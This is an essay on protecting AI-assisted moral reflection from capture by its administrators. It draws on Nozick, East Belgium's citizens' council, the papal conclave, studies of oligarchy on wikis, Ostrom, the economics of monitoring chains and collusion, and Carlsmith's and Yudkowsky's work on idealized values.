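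Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and sharing access to powerful systems among several groups. A developer running a reflection environment could do both by letting outside auditors examine its AI adviser and offering participants advisers from rival companies. Those advisers would be unlikely to share a loyalty to any one developer, but they might all be biased the same way on whether to slow AI development, because the companies have similar interests on that question.

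## Decentralized and self-administered environments

Offering advisers from rival companies helps less if one developer still runs the environment they work in. Letting people choose among many environments with separate administrators, or run one themselves, would spread power more widely.

### Many environments and the freedom to leave

When there are many environments, each administrator still controls its own agenda, access and framing, but a single capture does less harm. If 20 environments each have an independent 5% chance of capture, there is a 64% chance that at least one is captured, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance that most are. This calculation doesn't hold if the environments share a weakness. For example, if all 20 rented the same AI adviser from one developer, they could all be captured together.

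The administrators might be universities, churches, political movements or companies, with different views about what people should conclude. But nearly all of them would need participants, whether for money, for influence or to advance a cause. Participants can leave a private environment even if they have no way to dismiss its head.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick based his vision of the good society on this freedom. He asks readers to imagine any world they like, with other people in it. Everyone in that world can then imagine another one and move there. As *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out, leaving a world and creating a new one take no effort or resources. A world is stable only if nobody in it can imagine a better one that would last even if its inhabitants were equally free to imagine other worlds and move to them.

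Under these conditions, nobody can exploit anyone else. If Alice imagines a world in which everybody works for her, the others can imagine the same world without Alice and go there. She keeps only companions who gain at least as much from her presence as they give up for it. Likewise, if participants thought an administrator chose speakers unfairly, they could recreate the environment with a different administrator.

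Nozick's real-world version is a framework of many communities, each run on whatever principles its members accept. The communities can be strict, as the title of *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) suggests. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) emphasizes his view that people and their relationships are too complex for anyone to design a single best society. He thought it better to try many societies and let people abandon the bad ones. This approach is attractive for moral reflection because nobody knows the best order of topics or the right number of advisers either.

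### Where exit fails

In practice leaving is hard, and an administrator can get away with any steering that bothers participants less than moving would. Someone who has spent five years in an environment and would have to repeat two of them elsewhere will tolerate a lot of steering. Leaving also tends to get harder over time. An administrator could treat newcomers well and start steering them once they had friends, notes and a familiar AI adviser that they would hate to lose.

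Leaving is easier when people can take their work with them. In 2010, many editors of WoWWiki, an encyclopedia about a computer game, objected to a redesign by its host, Wikia. The content was free to copy, so they took it to a new site with a different host. In 2018 Wikia, by then called Fandom, bought the business that hosted the new site, and in 2023 editors moved again. A reflection environment could let participants take their records with them, but this would help little if one company could buy all the alternatives.

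A second problem is that an environment can influence whether people want to leave. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that those who most need to leave a group are often the least able to, because the group has controlled their education and taught them what to expect from life. Amish teenagers in the United States decide whether to join the church, and more than four in five do. They may join because Amish life is good, but they may also join because most of them left school at about 14 and could lose much of their community if they refused.

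A reflection environment makes this problem worse because it exists to help people revise their values. Participants may come to prefer their administrator's way of reasoning and find every other environment shallow. Participants who don't notice that they are being steered, as seems to have happened with Teng and colleagues' chatbot, have no reason to leave. Regular visits from people in other environments might help, and so might a compulsory month away before any final decision.

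Competition for participants may also favor pleasant environments over good ones. Suppose one environment flatters its members and loses 5% of them a year, while another challenges its members and loses 10%. If they start at the same size and nobody joins, the flattering one will be about three times as large after 20 years. Participants may never find out whether their moral conclusions were sound, so a low departure rate is weak evidence of how well an environment helps people think.

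Exit can hide disagreement. Suppose two environments of 100 people are each split 60 to 40 on whether animals should have legal rights, with the majority in favour in one and against in the other. If the minority in each environment moves to the other, both will report unanimous conclusions, although nobody has changed their mind. The economist Albert Hirschman noted in 1970 that the people who leave a declining organization first are often the ones who would have complained most effectively, so an administrator might be glad to see them go.

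Someone also has to stop administrators from trapping people in their communities. In Nozick's framework, a minimal state protects people's right to leave and prevents communities from attacking one another. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports that the political theorist Chandran Kukathas rejects Nozick's claim that the framework is equivalent to such a state. Any enforcer needs enough power to overrule every administrator, which makes it an attractive target for capture.

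### Deliberating apart and meeting again

People can also use separate environments to protect themselves from each other. In Christiano's proposal for decoupling deliberation from competition, Alice and Bob might think separately, perhaps for a very long time, until each is ready to face the other's arguments. They could still trade or cooperate, but they couldn't really learn from each other.

Separate environments would also make steering easier to measure if a lottery assigned people to them, as one did for the discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe. If people choose their own environment, the evidence is weaker, because the groups may have disagreed from the start.

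Christiano worries that the groups might be unable to reconvene. While they are apart, either could decide to treat the other as an adversary, and the other would find that hard to detect. Negotiating in good faith might then be impossible until technology had stopped advancing. Christiano suggests that Alice and Bob could share detailed histories of how they reached their views, or that each could join a new community whose origins both sides trust. He calls these approaches exotic and expects the whole process to be messy.

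Administrator capture adds a difficulty because Bob may sincerely believe what his administrator led him to believe, so checking his sincerity would not reveal the capture. A full history could reveal it, but the administrator probably keeps the records. Alice would need logs that outsiders had copied as they were made, including what the administrator had left out. The new communities would need administrators too, so they could face the same difficulty.

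The balance of power may also shift while people are thinking. Alice and Bob might have agreed to treat each other with respect when neither knew who would end up stronger. Once Alice's AI systems have clearly won the competition, she has less reason to agree. Christiano proposes that they quickly make a minimal agreement to avoid learning who is winning until they have settled the rest. Another option is to divide resources later, according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing who would win. The first option gives a good deal of power to whoever keeps the news out, and the second gives it to whoever makes the prediction.

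### Competition as a sanity check

Protecting many groups from competition also protects the ones that reason badly, as Christiano concedes. Wei Dai thinks Christiano understates the problem. In Dai's view, today's standards of reasoning spread largely because societies that adopted them won wars or became richer, and other societies copied them to keep up. Without that pressure, standards might drift as clothing fashions do, since people partly choose beliefs to signal which group they belong to. Dai pointed to worsening political argument as a sign that the drift had already begun.

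Christiano replied that there was little evidence of permanent decline, and that violence or insecure property played a large part in many of the feared scenarios. Dai guessed that failures of deliberation would destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that avoidable failures would destroy 10% and harder ones another 10%. He thought competitive pressure might halve the first loss but would mostly not fix the second, so even on his figures, competition might save about 5% of that value. These are personal guesses, but they show how much depends on whether isolated groups can correct themselves.

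I don't think competition would do much to correct moral mistakes, even if it corrects factual ones. A community with false beliefs about engineering will have worse bridges than its neighbours, but mistaken moral views about animals may give it an advantage, such as cheaper food.

Christiano suggests that careful groups look for choices that would make them lose in the outside world, and then ask whether they still endorse those choices. He prefers this to forcing everyone back into competition. Groups could also compete in safer ways, such as by being good places to live. That resembles Nozick's framework and shares its weakness, which is that an unpleasant truth can drive people away. Christiano is more worried about people asking their AI systems to lock in a bad view, and leans toward restricting some kinds of binding commitment. In a system of many environments, such a limit would keep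 people free to change their conclusions and to move elsewhere.

### Participants in charge

Participants who run their own environment can remove a bad administrator without leaving. No group has run its own environment for open-ended moral reflection, but the permanent citizens' council of East Belgium and the papal conclave, where cardinals elect a new pope, are partial models.

| Question | East Belgium's citizens' council | Papal conclave |
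|---|---|---|
| Who controls the process? | The council chooses topics, experts and facilitators, with heavy reliance on staff | Earlier popes wrote the rules and appointed the electors |
| What do they stand to gain or lose? | Usually little, beyond living under any new laws | A great deal, since one elector will almost certainly become pope |
| Who can remove them? | Regular rotation replaces council members, and parliament could change the system | Nobody can remove an elector during the conclave |
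| What exit do they have? | They can resign, but new laws still apply to them | They can leave, but may return only after illness or for a reason the majority accepts |

### The citizens' council of East Belgium

East Belgium is a German-speaking region of about 80,000 people with its own parliament. In 2019 the parliament created a council of 24 citizens, who set the questions for temporary citizens' assemblies. Each assembly has 25 to 50 members chosen by lot, and the council's members are drawn by lot from people who have already served in an assembly. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?* (Junius, 2025) describes 18-month council terms, with a third of the members replaced every six months. The council needs a two-thirds majority to set a question.

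This arrangement separates choosing a question from answering it. Council members who care about housing can put it on the agenda, but a different group writes the recommendations. Frequent rotation also makes it hard for any member to build a following.

But rotation gives more influence to those who stay. Junius interviewed 17 people in 2023, including four council members and ten assembly members, and found that the council relied heavily on its permanent secretariat, a small team of parliamentary staff. The secretariat drew up the list of experts, and the council had always accepted it. One council member said the council met only once a month and would find it very hard to tell if the secretariat manipulated the selection. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) describes inviting experts and choosing the moderator as the secretary's job, although the council formally holds that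 power.

Junius studied opportunities for capture and did not find that anyone had used them. The interviewees were a convenience sample, and most had never thought about the risk. A parliamentary official admitted that holding so much subtle power was sometimes uncomfortable. The checks worked in at least one case, when assembly members and academic observers complained that a facilitator was steering the discussion too much and the organizers replaced the facilitator.

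The council may have become more assertive since then. In 2023 its members told Junius that they had left the secretariat to follow up on recommendations because they lacked the time and energy. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reported that the council regularly arranged meetings with ministers and sent representatives to parliamentary committees.

Parliament has gained some influence over the agenda. Velghe and colleagues report that at least one topic must now come from parliament's bureau, where all the parties are represented. According to Pesch, a journalist at the regional broadcaster BRF, the council will be able to choose from three proposals. Parliament can therefore ask for advice it intends to use, but whoever draws up the list can still exclude other topics. In November 2026, residents could also propose topics for the next assembly and vote on them,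 while the council kept the final choice (BRF's *Bürgerrat Ostbelgien sucht neue Themen für Bürgerversammlung 2027*).

Setting the agenda doesn't give citizens control of the result. In *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues examined what politicians did with 44 recommendations from the first two assemblies, which covered care and inclusive education.

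| Response | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Full support | 8 |
| Support with minor changes | 7 |
| Support with major changes | 11 |
| Already exists | 9 |
| Refused | 9 |

Some major changes replaced the original idea. For example, one assembly wanted several forms of nursing training that students could switch between, but the politicians instead proposed easier entry for people with lower care qualifications. The pandemic had disrupted both assemblies, which may have weakened their proposals. Later assemblies had some clear successes. One proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools, and a later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025, according to Carnegie UK.

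Parliament could not make the recommendations binding because the Belgian constitution reserves lawmaking for parliament and government, as Clarenne (2023) explains in *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht*. The current rules oblige the region's parliament to debate the recommendations and give reasons for its response, but it is not certain that the region may impose even this duty. A self-run environment can likewise depend on an outside authority that has promised to listen.

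### The papal conclave

To keep insiders from changing the rules, the papal conclave forbids cardinals to amend those set by earlier popes, though they may settle doubtful points of interpretation. Cardinals under 80 meet in seclusion, without phones, newspapers or contact with outsiders. They vote by secret ballot up to four times a day, and a candidate needs two-thirds of the votes.

The pope who wrote the rules for a conclave has died or resigned by the time they apply, so he can't adjust them to help a favourite. But bad rules can still favour one side. In 1996 John Paul II allowed the electors to drop the two-thirds requirement after about 30 unsuccessful ballots and elect a pope by simple majority. A bare majority could then have refused to compromise and waited until it could drop the requirement. Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds rule in 2007.

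Popes also control access to the conclave, because they appoint the cardinals. Francis had appointed 108 of the 133 who elected Leo XIV in 2025. Nobody can know whom a differently chosen group would have elected, but fixed rules and a secret ballot don't prevent a past administrator from influencing the outcome by choosing the electors. East Belgium's lottery protects better against this influence.

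Seclusion did not always keep out political pressure. From the 17th century, the Catholic monarchs of France, Spain and Austria claimed the right to veto a candidate. In 1903 Cardinal Jan Puzyna of Kraków announced that Emperor Franz Joseph of Austria objected to Mariano Rampolla, who had led the previous ballot with 29 of 62 votes. The cardinals protested, and Rampolla rose to 30 votes before losing to Giuseppe Sarto, who became Pius X. Sarto's support had grown from 5 votes to 10 before the veto, so Rampolla might have lost anyway.

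In 1904 Pius X abolished the veto and threatened any cardinal who delivered one with excommunication. Sealing the conclave had not kept out the emperor's influence because one of the electors delivered his veto. An outsider could similarly influence a reflection environment through a participant or that participant's personal AI. A ban helps only if participants fear the penalty, and expulsion from a discussion might matter less to someone with a wealthy patron than excommunication does to a cardinal.

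A conclave decides one question, usually within days, and its members already share a religion. People who reflect for years may discover that a rule is harming them, and would need a way to change it. They could let each group change the rules only for later groups, as popes do for future conclaves. A majority would then find it harder to rewrite the rules during a dispute it was losing.

### How insiders take control

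The sociologist Robert Michels argued in 1911 that self-governing organizations tend to come under the control of a few leaders, a tendency he called the iron law of oligarchy. He studied European socialist parties, especially in Germany, and found that even parties devoted to equality had entrenched leaders. Large organizations need people who understand the finances, write the newspapers and negotiate with outsiders. Those people become hard to replace, and ordinary members are often too busy or too grateful to challenge them. The leaders then start to put the organization's survival, and their own positions, ahead of its original aims.

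Doing without formal leaders doesn't prevent capture. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), Jo Freeman, an activist in the American women's movement, described how groups without formal leaders acquired informal ones. Friends talked between meetings, listened to one another more than to outsiders and settled matters before anyone else arrived. They didn't necessarily plan this, and often didn't see themselves as an elite. Because nobody had appointed them, the group had no way to dismiss them. Freeman recommended that groups assign tasks openly, hold people responsible for them, rotate the jobs and share information widely. The essay draws on experience and offers no measurements. The pattern it describes would be easy to miss in a reflection environment whose members took pride in having no administrator.

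Wikis allow a much larger test because they record every edit. Shaw and Hill, in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), studied 683 wikis hosted by Wikia, roughly the top 1% of its wikis by number of contributors. Their data covered every week from each wiki's founding until April 2010, a total of 146,858 wiki-weeks. Anyone could contribute, but only administrators could delete pages or ban users. There was no limit on how many administrators a wiki could have, and adding one required no extra resources.

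Shaw and Hill tested three predictions of Michels's theory, controlling for each wiki's age, current activity and number of administrators.

| As the number of contributors grew | What Shaw and Hill found |
|---|---|
| Would wikis become less likely to add administrators? | Yes. A doubling of contributors went with about 14% lower odds of adding one in a given week |
| Would administrators do more of the editing on pages about rules and policy? | Yes, but the increase was small |
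| Would administrators undo more edits by experienced contributors? | Yes, but the increase was small |

The third test is meant to measure a conflict of interest between leaders and members. Administrators often undo vandalism, so Shaw and Hill counted only undone edits by people with at least five surviving contributions and no more than a quarter of their edits undone. Some of those edits may still have been undone because they were bad. For a typical wiki, the second and third effects amounted to a fraction of an edit per week, which members might barely notice.

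The study was observational, so something else about the wikis that grew could explain the pattern. Shaw and Hill also found exceptions that looked more democratic. Konieczny's *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009) traced how one important Wikipedia policy developed and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy. It examined a single policy on an unusually large site, so its findings are compatible with a modest average trend toward oligarchy elsewhere. "Iron law" is too strong a term for that trend, but participants can't assume that open membership will keep power spread out.

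Wikis also cast doubt on the idea that being free to leave is enough to prevent capture. Contributors could leave whenever they liked, yet power still became more concentrated. Shaw and Hill mention earlier work suggesting that organizations may be less democratic when members can leave easily, perhaps because unhappy members leave instead of demanding a vote.

### What makes self-government last

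The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many groups had governed themselves for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that shared pastures, fisheries, forests or irrigation water, and identified eight principles that separated lasting arrangements from failures. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 said that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Everyone could see the cows, so cheating was difficult. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found her principles well supported.

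| Ostrom's principle | Does it carry over to moral reflection? |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Partly. A group can list its participants, but its conclusions may affect people and animals who aren't in it |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Yes. A religious community and a group of philosophers may need different schedules and advisers |
| Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Partly. Insiders may change the rules to entrench themselves |
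| Monitors who are users or answer to them | For procedures only. Participants can check speaking time or an AI adviser's instructions, but not whether a conclusion is true |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Yes. A warning is less likely than immediate expulsion to silence dissent |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Yes, for matters such as a biased briefing or a missing expert |
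| Outside authorities respect the right to self-organize | Yes, but they may withdraw that respect later |
| Several layers of organization for larger systems | Partly. Small groups can govern themselves, but someone must run the layer above |

The biggest difference is that Ostrom's farmers and fishers knew what they wanted and could see when a field was dry or a catch was shrinking. People who are still working out their values have no comparable warning that a captured agenda has misled them. Her principles can therefore help a group run its procedures honestly, but they offer less protection against advisers who gradually change what members count as success.

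Scale also matters. Ostrom's main cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people who usually expected to live alongside one another for a long time. Members of a short-lived assembly have less reason to monitor its staff. In East Belgium, citizens rotated through the council while the secretariat stayed, so a rule meant to prevent entrenched members left the secretariat with more of the expertise. A self-run environment that relied on a permanent AI system for scheduling and research could have the same problem on a larger scale.

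Participants could reduce this dependence without doing all the work themselves. Two staff teams could prepare separate lists of experts, and the council could choose names from both. Staff could serve fixed, overlapping terms so that no one becomes the only person who knows how things work. An environment could also divide into groups small enough for members to know one another, with a shared body to handle money and disputes. But members would then have to keep anyone from capturing the shared body.

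## Who checks the people who check the administrator

Anyone strong enough to protect a shared body from capture may be strong enough to capture it. As an argument, the worry runs as follows:

1. An administrator with steering power may misuse it, so someone must oversee the administrator.
2. Anyone who can correct the administrator can also influence the outcome.
3. Anyone who can influence the outcome may misuse that influence, so they need an overseer too.

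Each new overseer then needs another, and no finite number is enough.

Even an honest administrator can steer a group by accident, so oversight is worth having whatever the administrator's character. Not everyone accepts that people in charge need an overseer. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) recalls that a speaker in Plato's *Republic* calls the idea of guarding a guardian absurd. The Roman poet Juvenal took the opposite view, and warned husbands that the guards they set over their wives could not be trusted either.

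An overseer's influence depends on what the overseer is allowed to do. An overseer who can rewrite a briefing has as much power over it as the administrator, while one who can only publish objections has less. An overseer who can only have the lottery for the order of topics redrawn can't choose the new order.

Each overseer may also have less influence than the person they oversee. If each could shift the outcome only a tenth as far, an endless line of them would add just a ninth to the administrator's own power to steer it. At some point another overseer would prevent too little misuse to justify adding them. Some devices need no guard, such as Hurwicz's example of a car park that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. A public lottery machine is similar, though someone has to install it honestly.

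Oversight could still succeed despite this argument, but a designer has to give each successive overseer less power, have the last overseer checked by someone already in the chain, or end the chain with a person or device that people have reason to trust.

### A founder who leaves

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that whoever designs a society's rules should hold no power under them. In *The Legislator*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), the founder is neither a ruler nor an official, because someone who commanded both the laws and the people would bend the laws to private aims. Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, therefore gave up the throne before giving the city its laws, and most Greek towns asked foreigners to write theirs. Rousseau's founder can't enact laws either, because only a free vote of the people can make a proposal binding.

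A reflection environment could copy this. Outsiders would write the rules, participants would vote on them, and the outsiders could hold no later post. Like a pope who sets the rules for a future conclave, the outsiders could not change the rules in the middle of a dispute, but their choices would remain in force after they left. According to Plutarch, Lycurgus made the Spartans swear to keep his laws until he returned from Delphi, then starved himself to death so that nothing could release them from the oath. But a founder who has gone can't correct mistakes, and someone still has to interpret the rules.

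Rousseau saw a deeper problem with the vote. People need good judgment to recognize good laws, but they are supposed to acquire that judgment by living under good laws, so "the effect would have to become the cause". Participants would likewise have to assess a reflection environment before gaining any wisdom it offers. Rousseau's founder avoids this problem by crediting the laws to the gods, which persuades people without reasoned argument. A reflection environment can hardly begin that way, since it exists to protect people from that sort of persuasion. Participants could instead approve the rules for a short trial and vote again afterwards, although by then the environment would have influenced them.

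### Guards in a circle

Hurwicz suggested arranging overseers in a circle instead of a line. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Three guards are then enough for every guard to be watched. Elections work in a similar way. The police protect citizens, officials supervise the police, and citizens can vote the officials out.

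The circle succeeds only if watching people makes them honest, which Hurwicz assumes here but does not prove. In his account, any set of rules creates a game in which players can also cheat, and enforcement works when cheating is less attractive than obeying.

That condition may fail in a reflection environment. Suppose an auditor watches the administrator, a jury of participants watches the auditor, and the administrator watches the jury for misconduct. If the auditor criticizes the administrator, the administrator could threaten to expel the jurors unless they dismiss the auditor. Strulovici (2021) makes the general form of this objection in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, arguing that monitors in a circle indirectly control the people who monitor them.

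### Testing the monitor in secret

A monitor may also be lazy. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010 working paper; 2012 journal article) describes a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with each night's bills. If Ann pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, Bob can report one without looking. If she pays a flat wage, he has no reason to look either. Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob now has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

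Rahman's main example adds a worker. An owner employs Friday to work and Robinson to monitor him. The owner usually tells Friday to work but occasionally, and secretly, tells him to shirk. Robinson earns money only if his report matches the instruction, which he has to discover by watching Friday. Suppose that watching costs Robinson effort worth $1 and that the owner tells Friday to work 90% of the time. The payments to Robinson are:

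| Robinson's report | If the owner told Friday to work | If the owner told Friday to shirk |
|---|---|---|
| Friday worked | $1.11 | $0 |
| Friday shirked | $0 | $10 |

If Robinson watches and reports truthfully, he earns $2 on average (0.9 × $1.11 + 0.1 × $10), or $1 after the cost of his effort. If he doesn't watch and always gives the same answer, he also averages $1, whichever answer he picks. Raising both payments by the same percentage makes watching the better choice. If they were doubled, he would average $3 after the cost of his effort by watching and reporting truthfully, and $2 by not watching.

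The owner can't stop testing altogether, because Robinson would then always know the right answer. The owner can make tests as rare as they like, but the rarer they are, the larger the prize for catching one must be. At one test in 100, the prize is $100. Similarly, Robinson need not watch Friday every time, but the less often he does, the more Friday must earn when Robinson confirms that he worked.

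Covert tests of this kind are common. Rahman mentions airport scanners that show inspectors false images of bombs, and police departments that drop wallets near officers to see whether they hand them in. In a reflection environment, a trust could secretly tell a facilitator to slant one summary in ten, and pay an auditor for identifying the slanted ones. These summaries might mislead participants, though. Rahman points out that Friday could do something harmless, such as changing the colour of his socks, so that the owner loses no work. A facilitator could misquote a date instead of slanting a summary. But an auditor who learned to spot wrong dates might still miss a slanted argument.

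The trust can also plant only the biases it recognizes. If none of its members realize that discussing animal suffering before population ethics changes people's conclusions, the trust will never test whether the auditor can detect bias in the order of topics.

Rahman argues that nobody needs to monitor the owner in a version with two workers. All payments in that version are between Robinson and the workers, so the owner neither gains nor loses money and has no reason to lie about the instructions. This argument would not apply to a trust whose members cared what participants concluded. Such members could quietly skip the tests that would expose a slant they liked.

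### What collusion does

Hurwicz's circle fails if its three guards agree to split the treasure. If the treasure is worth $90 and a guard earns $10 for reporting a theft, each guard does better by taking $30 and keeping quiet.

Collusion defeats Rahman's test even more easily, because Friday only has to tell Robinson what the owner said. Robinson can then give the right answer without watching, and Friday can shirk without losing pay. Rahman admits this weakness. Adjusted payments can remove Friday's reason to volunteer this information, but they can't stop Robinson from buying it. Rahman adds that a second worker makes a collusion-proof version possible. Strulovici notes that the owner and the worker could also make a corrupt deal.

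Larger rewards for honesty may not help. Strulovici studied a chain in which each monitor can accuse the previous one. Suppose an auditor catches a facilitator who faces a $1,000 fine. If the auditor's reward for reporting is $500, both gain when the facilitator pays $700 for silence. To prevent such deals, the reward must be at least $1,000. But a reward that size tempts the auditor to accuse people without investigating, so a second auditor must be able to punish false accusations.

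If false accusers have a 90% chance of being punished, the fine must be at least $1,111 to outweigh the $1,000 reward. The second auditor's reward must then match that fine, or the first auditor could pay for the second's silence too. By the twentieth repetition, the reward exceeds $8,000. Strulovici proved that if rewards have any upper limit, honest investigation breaks down at every level, including the first. The proof assumes that monitors care only about their own payoffs, that investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing, and that neighbours in the chain can always make deals.

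Not everyone fits the first assumption. Hurwicz calls people "intervenors" if their ethics rule out corruption and they have enough power or respect to discourage it in others. He thinks such people exist, though they may be rare. Strulovici also concludes that institutions depend on ethical behaviour. The chain of overseers could therefore end with people who would report wrongdoing even if they would gain more by staying silent.

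Moral reflection complicates this answer, because people can have ethical motives for steering it. An auditor who would never take a bribe might still overlook a briefing slanted against farmers if she believes that farming causes terrible suffering. An environment needs overseers who care about fair procedure even when it favours the other side, and they may be harder to identify than honest people. Pairing auditors who hold opposing moral views would help. Strulovici suggests that having two or more monitors at each level might make collusion harder, although they would then have to agree on their findings.

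Honest insiders also need protection from retaliation. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a monitor whom a corrupt agent can threaten. If investigations happen only after complaints, the agent can infer from an investigation that somebody complained. An environment could therefore also investigate at random, so that an administrator under investigation could not be sure that anyone had complained.

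### Trusting each body with less

Another approach is to limit what any overseer could do with their position. The obvious method is to divide power among several bodies, but the protection depends on how it is divided. If one body controls the agenda, another controls access and a third controls framing, an outsider who captures any one of them can steer the outcome, though less than a single administrator could. If all three must approve each important decision, the outsider has to capture all of them to push a bad one through, but a single captured body can block good decisions.

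Short terms limit how long a captured overseer can do damage, but they give permanent staff more power, as in East Belgium. Public records let people who hold no office check the administrator's work, for example by using a transcript to time the speakers. But a transcript doesn't reveal topics that never came up or show that the administrator chose the speakers for their charm.

### Parallel environments

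Several administrators could each run an environment on the same question, assign participants to the environments by lottery, and compare the results. The comparison would capture the combined effect of all the choices on which the administrators differed, so no one would need to judge whether an individual choice of speaker or wording was fair.

Each administrator should run several groups. In the invented example below, each figure is the percentage of a group that ends up supporting legal rights for animals.

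| Administrator | Four separate groups | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57, 58, 61, 64 | 60 |
| B | 55, 59, 60, 62 | 59 |
| C | 37, 38, 41, 44 | 40 |

Groups under the same administrator differ by up to 7 points, depending on who takes part and how the discussion goes. The gap of about 20 points between C and the others is too large to explain that way. With only one group per administrator, nobody could tell steering from the instability that concerns Gloor, who writes in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* that differing results from repeated runs would suggest something unreliable in the way people reflect.

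C may be captured, but the same figures could also arise if A and B share a bias or if C's groups heard a better argument. The administrators could swap briefings, speakers or AI advisers one at a time and see which swap changes the result. They should also keep their results sealed until everyone has finished, because otherwise a captured administrator could copy the others' conclusions to avoid suspicion.

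Comparing environments can reveal capture and also limit the damage it does. If five environments each recommend what share of a resource to spend on animals, and the organizers adopt the middle figure, two captured administrators can't push the result outside the range that the three honest ones recommend. This protection is weaker for conclusions that don't fit on a single scale, and it disappears if all five administrators share a bias.

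Someone still has to run the lottery, word the final questionnaire and publish the figures. These are small jobs compared with running an environment, and rival administrators have good reason to check the work. But the questionnaire needs particular care, because slanted wording could make different conclusions look alike.

### The same regress in moral philosophy

Even if everyone involved were honest, someone would still have to decide what a good environment is, and that decision requires some of the moral judgment that reflection was supposed to supply.

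Gloor uses this point to argue against postponing every moral conviction until after reflection. People who plan their own reflection must decide in advance such things as whether to trust a version of themselves with enhanced reasoning and whose company to keep. Gloor asks why, if they are qualified to make those judgments now, they can't form other convictions just as early. They may even be better at judging familiar moral questions than at planning a series of virtual-reality experiments.

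Reflection may still be worthwhile. Gloor thinks people who understand few of the options should stay open-minded, and expects better thinking conditions to bring new moral insights. But the argument gives participants a reason to bring some firm convictions, which could help them notice when an administrator is leading them astray.

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealized version of them would value. This view requires a procedure for idealizing people, and Carlsmith finds a problem with each way of choosing one.

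| How to choose the procedure | Problem |
|---|---|
| Find one that is best regardless of the person's attitudes | Even complete information doesn't tell people how to resolve conflicts between things they value |
| Let the person choose as they are now | They may be torn or choose badly, and nothing remains to correct them |
| Let the person choose after idealization | They need a procedure to get there, and many procedures produce people who approve of them |

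The last problem matters most for administrator capture. Carlsmith notes that someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could sincerely describe the brainwashing as seeing the light. He concludes that "self-ratification is too cheap" to identify the right procedure. Participants' praise for their environment when they leave is therefore weak evidence that they were treated fairly there.

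Adding checkers doesn't solve the problem either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, while ten more copies check every step. He then sees no reason not to use a hundred copies, or to add another layer to check the checkers. The regress arises even though nobody is dishonest, because wherever the checking stops, a further check might find a mistake.

One reply is that reasonable procedures may converge on the same conclusions, in which case the choice between them wouldn't matter. Carlsmith thinks this would be convenient but can't be taken for granted. Parallel environments would provide some evidence of whether they do, at least for the procedures people tried.

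Another reply is to tolerate some disagreement. People who can't agree on the best voting procedure can still all reject one that is terrible for everyone. Likewise, an administrator doesn't need a complete theory of reflection to rule out threats or lies. This helps with gross abuses, but reasonable designers disagree about many of the choices that steer people, such as the order of topics.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposes starting with modest improvements, such as removing the risk of extinction, and having each version of a person approve the next small step. Carlsmith finds this reasonable. But someone could approve every step and still end up somewhere their original self would never have agreed to go. The commenter concedes that even simple steps depend on values, and that early steps can change the balance of power within a group.

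Carlsmith argues that people must at some point choose what to value, and can't settle the question by working out what a hypothetical self would think. On this view, an administrator can't justify a design by claiming that it reveals what participants already value, so participants have more reason to insist on making the important choices themselves.

### Coherent extrapolated volition and the last judge

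In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tries to keep the builders of a very powerful AI from deciding humanity's future. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where those predicted wishes agree. Because the reflection would be predicted instead of taking place in a real environment, no administrator could flatter or exhaust the participants, but the participants also could not object along the way.

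The programmers would get no extra votes and write no list of moral principles. Yudkowsky also treats the procedure as only a starting point. The AI would first work out what process people would want instead, which might involve a different kind of AI or no AI at all. That would give humanity a chance to correct the programmers' mistakes, including mistakes in how they defined humanity's wishes.

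Before the AI acted, a "last judge" might approve or reject the predicted outcome, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether this would be necessary. The judge could stop the process but not adjust it. If the judge refused, the programmers could try another starting point, but Yudkowsky would allow them only about three tries in total. Picking one of three outcomes would give them about 1.6 bits of influence (log₂ 3), where one bit is a choice between two options.

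The limit matters because a judge who can refuse repeatedly can steer the outcome as well as block it. Suppose each try independently has a one-in-three chance of producing an outcome the judge likes. A judge who rejects everything else has a 70% chance of getting such an outcome within three tries, and a 99.8% chance within 16. An overseer who can keep ordering new lotteries has the same power. Counting bits also doesn't measure the stakes, since a single refusal could deprive humanity of a very good future.

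A judge might also refuse for bad reasons. Yudkowsky imagines showing America in 2000 to Americans in 1800. Some would have been horrified to see the federal government force the states to end slavery, and most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from 1800 might have vetoed two centuries of moral progress. Yudkowsky expects a good future to contain things that shock us, so the judge would have to be unusually tolerant, and someone would have to choose them.

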